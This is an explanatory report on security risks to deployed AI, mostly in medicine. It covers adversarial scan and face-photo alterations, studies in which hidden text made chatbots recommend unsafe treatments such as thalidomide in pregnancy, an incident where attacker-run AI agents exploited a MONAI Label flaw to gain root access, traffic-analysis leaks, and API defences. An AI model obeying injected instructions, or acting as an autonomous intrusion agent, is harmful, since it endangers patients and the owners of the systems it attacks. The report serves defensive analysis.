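Someone who can alter a scan before the model receives it can usually cheat in simpler ways, such as submitting another patient's scan or writing a false finding in the notes. Neither requires knowledge of machine learning. Models also make many mistakes when no one is attacking them. The gallbladder model that Raj and colleagues copied was wrong on one image in ten.

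This objection is strong when a radiologist reads every image. A change the radiologist can't see doesn't affect their own reading, so the attack works only if they defer to the model. An attacker who also wants to mislead the radiologist needs a forgery like those in the mammogram study.

The objection is much weaker when software makes the decision and nobody looks at the image. Suppose an insurer's model wrongly approves 2% of unjustified claims. A clinic that submits 1,000 unjustified claims would get about 20 paid. If it could alter the images so that half of the claims passed, it would get about 500 paid. Using other patients' scans could produce the same result, but an auditor might notice that the scans match someone else or contradict the patient's earlier ones. An altered scan still shows the right patient's anatomy, so it could pass an audit.

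Forging records by hand takes work for each patient, while a program can alter every image that passes through it. Hussain and colleagues' program took about three thousandths of a second per photograph on a graphics processor. An attacker can also choose which cases go wrong, while no one controls where ordinary errors fall. A hospital that knows its model is right on 90% of ordinary scans therefore doesn't know how often it would be right on altered ones.

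### Faces that no longer match

The attacks on match scores described earlier produce an image that a system accepts as someone else, whereas *ReFace* aims to stop a system from recognising someone. Hussain and colleagues trained a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a slightly altered version whose face template is as far as possible from the original's. No colour value changes by more than 3% of its range. The network is over 10,000 times as fast as methods that search for the best change to each photograph, so it could alter video in real time.

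The researchers trained the network on ten surrogate models, then tested it against Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft's Azure Face, neither of which they had used to design the changes. To test verification, they used 1,000 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person twice. To test identification, they had Rekognition search for each person in a gallery of 500.

| Test | Original photographs | Altered photographs |
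|---|---|---|
| Amazon, same-person pairs accepted | 91.0% | 30.2% |
| Amazon, all pairs judged correctly | 95.5% | 64.7% |
| Microsoft, same-person pairs accepted | 83.0% | 2.1% |
| Microsoft, all pairs judged correctly | 91.0% | 50.1% |
| Amazon, person correctly identified | 82.0% | 16.4% |

Microsoft's overall accuracy of 50.1% understates the attack's effect, because half the pairs showed different people and a service that rejected every pair would score 50%. The overall figures imply that both services still rejected at least 98% of the pairs of different people. The altered photographs therefore hid people's identities very effectively but would have given an impostor almost no help.

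Raising the match threshold to keep impostors out makes this problem worse, because an altered photograph only has to score below the threshold to avoid a match. The right threshold therefore depends on what the company uses the system for. In a login system, a failed match only keeps the attacker out of their own account. But if a company searches for faces to find people it has banned, or customers opening a second account under another name, the attacker benefits from a missed match.

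The same technique can protect people from being identified. Hussain and colleagues cite two earlier tools, Fawkes and LowKey, that alter photographs so that face recognition systems can't easily link them to a person. LowKey also worked against commercial services, though it took 32 seconds per image.

The tests date from 2022, and both services may have changed since. Kim and colleagues' tests on Rekognition in 2025 and 2026 show that a commercial service can still be vulnerable to images designed on a surrogate. But those attacks generated new faces to impersonate people, so they don't show how well small changes to an image would hide someone today. Hussain and colleagues also altered image files directly. Someone trying to avoid a street camera would have to change how their face looks to the camera, which is much harder.

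### Instructions in a medical chatbot's input

An attacker can mislead a language model with input written in plain words. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* explains that in prompt injection, the model treats the attacker's input as instructions to follow instead of data. This can happen because the model receives the developer's rules, the patient's question and any documents as one sequence of text, and nothing in that format reliably marks which parts it should follow.

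In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues in South Korea tested three inexpensive commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They used 12 invented cases, including a patient with a mild headache and a pregnant woman with nausea. They ran each case on each model three times with an attack and three times without, which gave 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls.

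Each dialogue had six turns. In the attacked dialogues, the researchers added hidden text to the patient's second message, which asked for a treatment. They counted the attack as successful if the model's reply recommended an unsafe or unsuitable treatment. For milder cases, such as recommending ginseng for diabetes, the hidden text used the patient's details to make the suggestion seem reasonable. For the most dangerous treatments, it cited invented studies and guidelines.

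The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the unsafe advice every time, and Claude gave it in 30 of 36 dialogues. Only 4 of the 108 control dialogues contained such advice. In 75 of the attacked dialogues, the model still gave the unsafe advice at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

The team then tried one case on three more capable models, using hidden text meant to make them recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four. None of the models did so without the attack. This is a serious failure, but five attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would happen. Even five successes out of five are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%.

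### Who has to control which text

For the attack on the more capable models, the researchers simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added the hidden text to the patient's first message before it reached the model. A harmful browser extension or plug-in could do this without the patient noticing. But code with that much access could often also rewrite the chatbot's reply on the patient's screen, and then it wouldn't matter how well the model resisted. The study is therefore a better measure of how readily the models follow hidden instructions than of the risk to a patient with a compromised browser.

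Prompt injection adds more to an attacker's options when they control only a small part of what the model reads.

| What the attacker controls | Who might control it | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's message on its way to the model | The maker of a browser extension or plug-in | Lee and colleagues |
| A passage in the patient's record | Another organisation or program that adds notes | Sakib and colleagues |
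| A document that the system looks up | Anyone who can publish or edit a source it uses | *MPIB* |
| Text hidden in an image or its metadata | Whoever supplies the file | Clusmann and colleagues |

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested the second case with 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. They added one passage to each patient's record arguing for a wrong answer. They also tested systems in which several language models discuss a case, because some of them might notice the problem. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the attack changed 28.7% of a single model's correct answers to the attacker's choice, and 26.8% and 21.7% of those from two discussion systems. With Llama-3.3-70B, discussion raised the figure from 52.2% to 60.9%.

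Discussion gave little protection because the models all read the same altered record. In one discussion system running on Llama, most models agreed on a wrong answer for about one-fifth of records without an attack and almost two-thirds under attack. The models often had enough medical knowledge to resist the attack. When Sakib and colleagues took cases where it had worked and asked the same model to check the added passage against the patient's symptoms and test results, the model rejected the passage 84–89% of the time.

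The third case depends on whether the system finds the attacker's document. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) uses 9,697 medical test items, 582 of which include a document with harmful advice, and measures how often models give dangerous answers when they are given such a document. To estimate the risk to a real patient, that rate must be multiplied by the chance that the system retrieves the document. If the system retrieved it for 5% of relevant questions and the model then gave harmful advice 30% of the time, 1.5% of the relevant questions would receive harmful advice.

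*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber et al., 2025) explains that attackers can also hide instructions in a picture, in its metadata or in characters that don't appear on the screen. A hospital that asks a model to interpret scans from elsewhere may therefore be giving it text that no doctor has read.

### Newer models and false statements

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 10,932 medical questions, adding a single false sentence that supported a wrong answer, such as an invented exception to a treatment rule. The sentence gave the model no instructions, so some people might not call this prompt injection, but it exploits the same reliance on whatever the input contains. With the false sentence added, GPT-5.4 got 36.1% of the questions it had first answered correctly wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 39.9% and Gemini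 3.1 Pro 65.0%.

Across all 11 model set-ups, the attack succeeded 69.5% of the time when the sentence seemed to come from a guideline or another official document, but only 18.5% of the time when it seemed to be the patient's own belief. Longer reasoning didn't consistently protect the models. It lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 39.6% to 36.1% but raised it against Gemini 3.1 Pro from 61.7% to 65.0%.

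Some of the changed answers may have been correct. Clinicians and clinical researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was still correct after the sentence was added in 84.3% of cases. The models also had no other evidence to check the added sentence against. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could search the web on one especially difficult set of questions, the attack's success rate fell from 81.5% to 16.1%.

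The danger also depends on what the attacker asks for. The medical tests in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Models generally refused direct requests for patients' personal details but readily accepted instructions to ignore an allergy, which can look like a doctor's judgement.

Outside medicine, *INFUSE* (2026) tested language models that encounter an attacker's text while carrying out tasks. The attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against GPT-5 Nano, a smaller version of GPT-5. A newer or more capable model is therefore not always safer. GPT-5's result is also far below the five out of five in the thalidomide test, so neither figure is a general measure of how easily an attacker can mislead it.

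Ordinary mistakes may still harm more patients than attacks do. GPT-5.4 got 18.7% of the *MedMisBench* questions wrong when they contained no false sentence. If someone attacked one question in a thousand, the model would make about 187 mistakes of its own per thousand questions, and the attacker would cause about 0.3. But an attacker who planted a false guideline about one drug could affect a large share of the questions about that drug, and all the resulting mistakes could point patients towards the same dangerous dose.

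## Attacks on the server and network traffic around a model

The attacks described so far use valid queries and leave the server working normally. But a prediction API is also ordinary software, often connected to a hospital's or bank's other systems, and a single fault in it can expose the model, its training data and its users' inputs. An attacker who controls the server can also change a diagnosis before it reaches the radiologist, even if the model resists every adversarial example.

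### The MONAI Label intrusion

This happened in September 2026 at the East Asian university mentioned earlier, whose server ran MONAI Label. Research teams use this software to label medical scans and train models on them. NVIDIA co-founded the MONAI project, and its *Introduction* lists MONAI Label in a development toolkit for data scientists and clinical researchers, so it is a research tool, not a diagnostic product. A MONAI Label server can still hold patients' scans and unfinished models. Its login is off by default, so anyone who can reach the server over the network can use it.

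Amazon's security researchers learned of the attack because the attacker had left a control panel on the internet without a password. The panel, which they found on 10 September, was for Cairn, an open-source program that runs AI agents. It contained the attacker's instructions and a history of what the agents had done. The attacker had given the agents a list of university addresses and the goal of getting "shell access", the ability to run commands on a server, but let them choose the methods.

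The attackers spent most of the first day failing, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026). They tried for about 16 hours to break into one university's database server, without success. They also collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers, then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, none of which worked.

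The agents then found MONAI Label on one of their targets. A flaw in the software let anyone who could reach the server save files outside the upload folders. The agents went from exploring the API to saving such files in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they used the flaw to get root access (full control of the machine). The Hacker News notes that some headlines wrongly implied this happened within the 11 minutes.

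According to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day*, Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was previously unknown, because it found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of it in vulnerability databases. It has only moderate confidence that the attacker was linked to China. The evidence is that the instructions were in simplified Chinese, the scripts used China's time zone, and the universities could plausibly interest China. Amazon didn't connect the attack to a known group or a government.

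The human operator stepped in for one session and connected the agents to a second university's network, which ran the same software. Amazon believes the attacker had broken in there through the same flaw but hasn't confirmed it. Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico, tomaron servidor en 11 minutos* (2026) notes that Amazon reported no theft of patients' images or data and named neither university. An intruder with root access could have copied any scans on the server or changed their labels so that researchers would train a faulty model, but Amazon has reported neither.

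### How long the flaw stayed open

The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage the attack could do, not how many servers have it. When The Hacker News covered the case on 21 November, the maintainers had corrected the source code but had not released a fixed version for users to install. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) reports that they released one the next day.

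| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | The attacker's campaign begins |
| 10 September | Amazon finds the control panel |
| 19 October | The maintainers correct the source code |
| 18 November | The maintainers publish a security advisory |
| 20 November | Amazon publishes its report |
| 22 November | The maintainers release version 0.8.6, which fixes the flaw |

The fixed version came 75 days after the campaign began. The correction had been public for the last 34 of those days, so anyone who read it could have worked out where the flaw was. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to NewsBreak's *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog*.

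Installing version 0.8.6 doesn't remove an intruder already on the server. If strangers could reach a server running an older version, the maintainers advise its owner to look for suspicious file changes before putting it back into service. They also recommend keeping the software off untrusted networks, turning on the login, and running it under an account with limited permissions. Limiting permissions matters because the intruders' files had only the permissions of the account that ran MONAI Label, which evidently had root privileges on the university's server.

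Security companies disagree about how much installing updates quickly helps against attackers like this. Help Net Security describes three other investigations of attacks that used Cairn. In one, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found that an attacker had breached 10 organisations in 25 operations, mostly through weak passwords, faulty logins and old flaws. It therefore recommends regular updates, better control of accounts and fewer exposed systems. Gambit Security, which investigated thefts from at least 27 companies, argues that fast updates are no longer enough. The MONAI Label case supports Gambit's view, since there was no update to install in September. A firewall could still have kept the agents from reaching the software, and a login would have been another barrier.

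The third company, NorForge, found that only about one in ten of the tasks it studied succeeded, and that those took just under 23 hours on average. That success rate may not deter an attacker whose agents can run overnight against many targets at once.

### Counting exposed servers

Researchers at Mysterium VPN, a company that sells software for private internet connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, Paganini reported in September 2026. An endpoint is an address where a program accepts requests, so one organisation can have many. For only 2% of the endpoints, the web server required a login before answering.

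The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone, because some programs let a visitor load a page but require a password or key to do anything useful. A login may still offer little protection if the owner never changed the example password. LiteLLM, for example, passes requests to commercial language models and stores the keys used to bill those requests. The security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM servers accepted the example administrator key (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key*, 2026). In Wiz's tests, this access exposed the stored keys and could lead to the owner's cloud accounts.

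The totals also depend heavily on how researchers search. Intruder, whose scan The Hacker News published in May, started with certificate transparency logs, public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. From these, Intruder found about two million hosts with one million exposed services. A server without such a certificate would not appear in the logs. The earlier count of 175,000 exposed Ollama installations is almost five times Mysterium's total, although Ollama is only one program. The scans may also overlap, so adding their totals could count some servers more than once.

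None of these totals measures how many hospitals are at risk. The address of a server in a commercial data centre often identifies the hosting company rather than the clinic that rents the machine. An exposed endpoint could be part of a hospital's system, a student's experiment or a security company's decoy. Scans from the internet also miss servers inside a hospital's network, which an intruder could reach from an employee's infected computer.

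In one of Intruder's examples, a chatbot on an open server exposed a user's entire conversation history. In another, more than 90 exposed systems, in sectors including government and finance, revealed their chatbots' instructions and the steps the chatbots followed. A visitor could have changed those steps or poisoned the answers. If a clinic left a medical chatbot open in this way, a stranger who knew nothing about prompt injection could read patients' questions and change the advice they received.

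### What encrypted traffic reveals

An attacker who can't get into a server may still be able to watch its encrypted traffic. An internet provider, an employer or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can do this.

Encryption leaves message sizes and timing visible, which matters for chatbots because most of them stream their replies, sending each word or group of words as soon as the model produces it. Encryption usually adds about the same number of bytes to each piece, so longer pieces still look longer. If a service sent one word at a time, the reply "Insulin lowers blood sugar" would appear as four pieces of 7, 6, 5 and 5 bytes, plus the bytes that encryption adds to each. Many other sentences fit that pattern, but a full reply may contain hundreds of pieces, and replies about one topic tend to share words, length and structure. An attacker can therefore collect replies on that topic and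 train a classifier to recognise their sizes and timing.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this attack on 28 popular language models. They collected replies to 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal and to about 11,700 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. For many models, the classifiers scored above 98% on AUPRC, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the attack finds).

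As with membership inference, false alarms matter more when the target is rare, so the researchers also estimated the results for 10,000 unrelated conversations to every one on the topic. For many models, the attack could still find 5–20% of the conversations on the topic without a false alarm. If an internet provider watched a million conversations, 100 of them on the topic, the attack would flag 5 to 20 of those 100 and no others.

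The claim of no false alarms is uncertain because the test included only about 11,700 unrelated questions. Even if a classifier flagged none of them, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900. If unrelated conversations outnumber those on the topic by 10,000 to one, that rate would produce two or three false alarms for every conversation on the topic, so false alarms would outnumber correct detections.

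A patient who asks about the same illness repeatedly gives an observer more chances to detect the topic. If the attack detects it in each conversation with a probability of 5%, and the conversations are independent, it has a 40% chance of detecting at least one in ten. At 20%, the chance is 89%. The researchers tested the method on questions about money laundering. It could also work on questions about HIV or abortion, but its accuracy may be different. The attacker has to choose the topic in advance and learns only that someone asked about it, not what they wrote.

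McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding a random amount of filler to each piece, sending several words together, and inserting fake pieces into the stream. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. Filler, for example, hides the size of a piece but not when the service sent it. When Microsoft published the research in November 2025, it said that it, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service began adding random text of varying length to streamed replies, and Mistral made a similar change.

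A service can avoid most of the problem by sending the whole reply at once, although users then have to wait longer. Lunit's chest X-ray API already returns complete results. An observer could still learn something if replies with more findings were longer, but the company could prevent this by padding every reply to the same size.

### When a face leaks

Someone whose facial data is stolen can't change their face as they would a password, and the same face may unlock their phone, their bank account and the door at work.

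Companies can also store passwords more safely than faces. A careful company keeps only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is very hard to convert back. When a customer logs in, the server hashes what they typed and checks whether the two hashes are identical. This doesn't work for a face, because two photographs of one person never give exactly the same template, and a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. The company therefore usually keeps templates in a form that still describes the face, so an attacker can turn a stolen template back into a usable image.

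BioStar 2, a system made by the South Korean company Suprema, uses fingerprints and faces to control access to buildings. In August 2019, Noam Rotem and Ran Locar, researchers working with the privacy website vpnMentor, found a BioStar 2 database open to the internet. They reported 27.8 million records, including the fingerprints of more than a million people, face recognition data, photographs, and unencrypted passwords. They could also change records, so an intruder could have added their own fingerprint to an employee's account and walked into the building. The researchers did not establish that anyone had stolen the data. Suprema closed the database about a week after they found it, and later said the incident affected only a limited number of customers who used its cloud API.

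In October 2025, the messaging company Discord announced that someone had gained access to its customer support data through an outside provider. The breach may have exposed about 70,000 users' photographs of their government identity documents, which they had sent to appeal decisions about their age. The attackers claimed to have far more photographs, but Discord rejected their figure as part of an attempt to extort money. 5CA, the provider Discord named, denied that anyone had hacked its systems.

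The intruder in this case reached the photographs through a support system, without having to defeat a face recognition model or a liveness check. The photographs were there because people had to review cases that the automated check couldn't settle. A bank that sends difficult identity checks to human reviewers creates a similar collection of documents, and a thief who copied it would have each customer's name, date of birth and face photograph.

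## Which deployments are most exposed

An attack that works in a laboratory may pose little risk to a real service if attackers can't reach the model, they have nothing to gain, or a person catches the mistake. Two deployments of the same model can face very different risks. Six factors account for most of the difference: who can query the model, how much information its replies contain, how sensitive its training data is, who would gain from an attack, whether a person checks the result, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

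### Seven deployments compared

The table covers typical examples of each deployment, and "high" always means more exposed. A hospital risk score might estimate how likely a patient is to need intensive care. Driving perception means the models that find pedestrians and other vehicles in a car's camera images. The ratings are judgements, and the attacker's motivation is especially hard to rate because, as Song and colleagues point out, it depends on the situation.

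| Deployment | Open access | Rich replies | Sensitive training data | Gain for an attacker | No human check | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud imaging diagnosis | Medium: needs a customer's key | High: scores, heat maps, text | High: patients' scans | Medium: rivals, dishonest billing | Low: a radiologist usually reads the scan | High: a missed cancer can spread |
| Hospital risk scores | Low: usually inside the hospital's own systems | Medium: one number, but a precise one | High: diagnoses and hospital visits | Low: few outsiders benefit | Medium: staff may not recheck "low-risk" patients | High: treatment may come too late |
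| Patient-facing chatbots | High: any patient | High: free text | Medium: depends on whether developers used patients' notes | Medium: sellers of a treatment | High: patients often read the advice alone | High: some drugs do permanent damage |
| Remote identity checks | High: any applicant | Low: pass or refusal | Medium: faces, though the customers' own photos matter more | High: money and accounts | High: staff see only doubtful cases | Medium: banks can refund money, but victims can't change their faces |
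| Police face search | Low: approved officers | High: photos of possible matches | High: faces of people who may not have agreed | Medium: wanted people, dishonest insiders | Medium: officers may trust a wrong match | High: wrongful arrest |
| Fraud detection | High: every payment is a query | Low: approved or declined | Medium: spending histories | High: stolen money | Medium: staff check mainly flagged payments | Low: banks can usually refund the loss |
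| Driving perception | Low: no public API | Low: only the car's movements | Low: mostly street scenes | Low: few ways to profit | High: no time to check | High: injury or death |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because an attack can fail when one rating is low, even if all the others are high. Suppose altered scans fool a model half the time. If a radiologist catches 90% of the resulting errors, 5% of the altered scans lead to a wrong diagnosis, compared with 50% if nobody checks.

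Remote identity checks are the most exposed to fraud because anyone can apply, a successful attempt is immediately profitable, and software makes most of the decisions. Returning only pass or fail blocks the attack that rebuilt faces from 100 match scores, but it doesn't stop someone who already has the victim's photograph.

Chatbots are less exposed because someone who types instructions into one is usually the only person misled by the response. Far fewer people can insert text into another patient's conversation.

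Imaging services are more exposed to copying and to privacy attacks, since their replies are detailed and some patients stand out in the training data. RAND rates the consequences of copying a model, known as model extraction, as high, but most of those it lists, such as lost revenue and reputation, harm the model's owner rather than patients. Simple risk scores can be even easier to copy, but outsiders usually can't query them.

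Restricting access to a model protects it only if the software enforcing the restriction is secure. MITRE, a US nonprofit, describes an example in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In 2020, researchers at the security company spiderSilk found that anyone could register an account on the server holding the private source code of Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces. The code contained keys to cloud storage with 70,000 video samples.

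Fraud detection attracts the same criminals as identity checks and is just as easy to query, but a bank can usually repay victims of card fraud. Driving perception usually runs inside the vehicle, because a car can't wait for a distant server before braking. An attacker therefore can't query the model over the internet, but they can place a misleading object in front of the camera, or buy the car and study its computer. Researchers at the company Skyld similarly recovered models from the Google Photos Android app, including some that Google had encrypted.

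Few surveys measure how much access companies give outsiders. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, 15.5% of them in healthcare. Of all respondents, 32.8% let outsiders query their model and see its outputs, while 25.1% gave outsiders no access. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, and another 16% set no limit. Eight of 11 published black-box evasion attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries, enough to rebuild a face if the service also returned match scores.

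### Utah's prescribing pilots

The amount of human checking can change while a service is running. In October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the state set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses one of eight topical medicines, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

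A physician reviews every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month.

If reviewers pick that 10% at random, a single wrong prescription has a 90% chance of going unreviewed, and there is a 35% chance that none of ten wrong prescriptions is reviewed. The patient may have used the medicine for weeks before the review, and a reviewer who sees an altered photograph may still agree with the AI's choice.

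The pilot's low stakes make up for much of this. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients can already buy some of the medicines without a prescription, so an attacker would gain very little. The same review schedule would be much riskier for a drug that people misuse or resell. Nolla's app also collects face photographs and medical histories, which a thief could use whatever the AI prescribes.

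Utah is similarly loosening review in a pilot where Doctronic's AI renews some prescriptions that doctors have already written. Utah's medical licensing board protested that the state hadn't consulted it, and the state kept the pilot but removed two drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), explains that at first physicians approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, and that once the AI has shown consistent safety, they review renewals soon after it issues them.

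A third company, Legion, handles psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly.

The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The targets also leave a security risk unmeasured, because they cover only how the AI handles ordinary requests. An AI could meet them and still fail whenever someone deliberately misled it. In the acne pilot, the company reports monthly to the state on matters such as patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. These reports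 would reveal an attack only if it harmed patients noticeably.

### Crimes against identity checks

At the end of July 2026, ATLAS contained 68 case studies. MITRE classed 18 as incidents and 50 as exercises, in which researchers or a company's own testers demonstrated an attack. None of the 68 involved a medical model, but several involved face recognition.

The largest face recognition fraud in the collection began in 2018. Two people in China bought personal details and high-resolution face photographs on an online black market. They used software to turn the photographs into videos of blinking faces, then fed the videos to the Shanghai tax office's face recognition service in place of live camera footage. Once the service accepted the faces, they used a shell company to send false invoices through the tax system and collected $77 million.

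The face-matching model was arguably right, because the videos showed the people whose identities the fraudsters had stolen. The service failed to detect that nobody was in front of the camera. The fraudsters therefore didn't need match scores, a surrogate model or knowledge of how the system compared faces.

A fraudster in the United States used an even simpler method to file at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. He forged driving licences with other people's details and photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in each selfie. ID.me, the company that checked applicants' identities, accepted the licences and matched the selfies to them. He received at least $3.4 million, and in May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

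More recently, criminals have started selling such methods ready-made. In October 2024, researchers at Cato Networks, a security company, found a tool called ProKYC on sale for opening fraudulent accounts, for example at cryptocurrency exchanges. It creates false identity documents and matching deepfake selfie videos. MITRE lists ProKYC as an incident, but the tool's sale doesn't show how many accounts its buyers have opened.

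### Tests and laboratory experiments

iProov, which sells face verification, showed that a similar method can defeat a liveness check. SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that the company's testers used widely available face-swapping tools and a virtual camera to complete an identity check under a false name. They did this in a test environment, so it was not a crime and nobody lost money. iProov also benefits commercially when customers worry about deepfakes, although that doesn't make the result wrong.

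Other researchers have tested services already in commercial use. In 2020, MITRE's team fooled a commercial face identification service by changing something physical instead of editing an image file. The table groups the main evidence by type.

| Type of evidence | Face and identity systems | Medical models |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Shanghai tax fraud, ID.me fraud, sale of ProKYC | None in ATLAS |
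| Tests of commercial services | MITRE's test, Rekognition attacks, dating-app badges | Altered scans and hidden text given to general-purpose models |
| Laboratory experiments | iProov's test, attacks on open-source face models | Copies of ultrasound models, membership inference on clinical data |

The MONAI Label intrusion isn't in this edition of ATLAS because it happened after July. It was a real attack on medical software, but it targeted the server, not the model.

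The two columns differ most in the first row. Researchers have shown that both kinds of model are vulnerable, but the documented crimes are against identity checks, where a successful attack leads directly to money. The criminals used much simpler methods than the researchers.

### What practitioners have seen

Surveys can reveal attacks that never reach the news. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but when asked what had happened, only five (3.6%) described an attack on a model. The others reported data breaches or ordinary security problems, or gave too little detail to tell.

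Even some of the five were doubtful. Two described image recognition errors that led self-driving vehicles onto dangerous paths, but weren't sure anyone had caused them deliberately. One said that job applicants were gaming a recruitment system. Another said that people hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and had stalled or sabotaged the work. The fifth gave only a vague account of someone retraining systems to produce false outputs.

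None of the five descriptions mentions a medical model, but only 18 respondents worked in healthcare. If 5% of people in such jobs had noticed an attack, there would still be a 40% chance that none of the 18 had. The researchers also recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not represent the whole industry.

Many respondents doubted that anyone would want to attack them. One wrote of the threat to training data, "we do not think any actor would be sufficiently motivated to attempt it". About half the respondents rated an attack in the next 12 months as unlikely or very unlikely, while 17.2% rated it as likely or very likely. These ratings are only expectations, and people who have never looked for attacks may expect few.

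### Are attacks on medical models rare or unseen?

One explanation for the lack of documented attacks is that simpler crimes, such as writing a false note or using a stolen password, pay better. This explanation fits the 32 AI security incidents in the database *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, many of which happened after organisations neglected ordinary security or privacy practices.

Attackers who do target a model also seem to prefer simple methods. In December 2022, Norton's researchers found signs of an attack in the logs of a commercial system that detects phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords. The attackers had altered the companies' logos by hand. This fooled the model that looked for copied brands, but other parts of the system still caught the sites.

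If this explanation is right, a careful search of medical APIs' logs would find very few attacks. New attacks would appear first where software approves payments without a person looking at the image. They would become more common if simpler frauds got harder or if someone sold a ready-made tool, as ProKYC's makers did for identity checks.

The other explanation is that attacks on medical models happen but nobody notices. A membership inference attack can take just one query, which looks like any customer's. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect attacks on their models or respond to them. In *Position* (2024), Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues wrote that nobody had proposed a system for collecting reports of AI security incidents, and suggested one.

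If this second explanation is right, the number of known attacks would rise as more companies kept and examined their logs, even if attackers changed nothing. Many attacks would also be discovered late or by accident, as the MONAI Label intrusion was. Even a large campaign can be hard to spot. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had sent Claude about 16 million queries through roughly 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, so many of the accounts may have looked normal on their own.

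The better explanation probably depends on the attack. Fraud usually leaves money missing, and California and ID.me eventually noticed the fraud in their case. If clinics were regularly fooling insurers' models on a large scale, auditors would probably have found at least a few cases by now. The lack of known cases is therefore moderate evidence that this kind of fraud is rare.

Privacy attacks don't leave a comparable trace. If an insurer learned of a patient's diagnosis through membership inference and raised their premium, the patient might never find out why, and the hospital would have no missing data to alert it. So the lack of known victims is very weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Copying falls somewhere in between, because a rival's product could be recognized as a copy if it repeated the original's unusual mistakes.

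In a talk titled *from practical machine learning security to incident reporting* (2025), Kathrin Grosse argued that attackers are already exploiting weaknesses in AI systems and proposed a framework for reporting incidents. Such reports would help decide between the two explanations only if companies also said how thoroughly they had looked for attacks. If several imaging providers searched years of detailed logs and found no attacks, that would be good evidence that attacks through their APIs are rare, but the same result from providers that keep no logs would be almost no evidence.

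## Defences at the API and their limits

A provider can limit who queries its model and how often, return less information, refuse suspicious queries, alter its answers, or train a model that is harder to fool. Most of these controls hinder some attacks but barely affect others, and several remove something honest customers need.

| Control | What it changes | Attacks it hinders most | Main cost |
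|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and rate limits | Who can ask, and how often | Copying, long searches for an adversarial example | Delays for busy customers |
| Fewer outputs | What each reply contains | Rebuilding faces from scores, copying simple models | Less information for doctors |
| Query monitoring | Which queries get an answer | Step-by-step searches | Refusals for real patients |
| Altered answers | Whether the reply is accurate | Copying | Wrong diagnoses |
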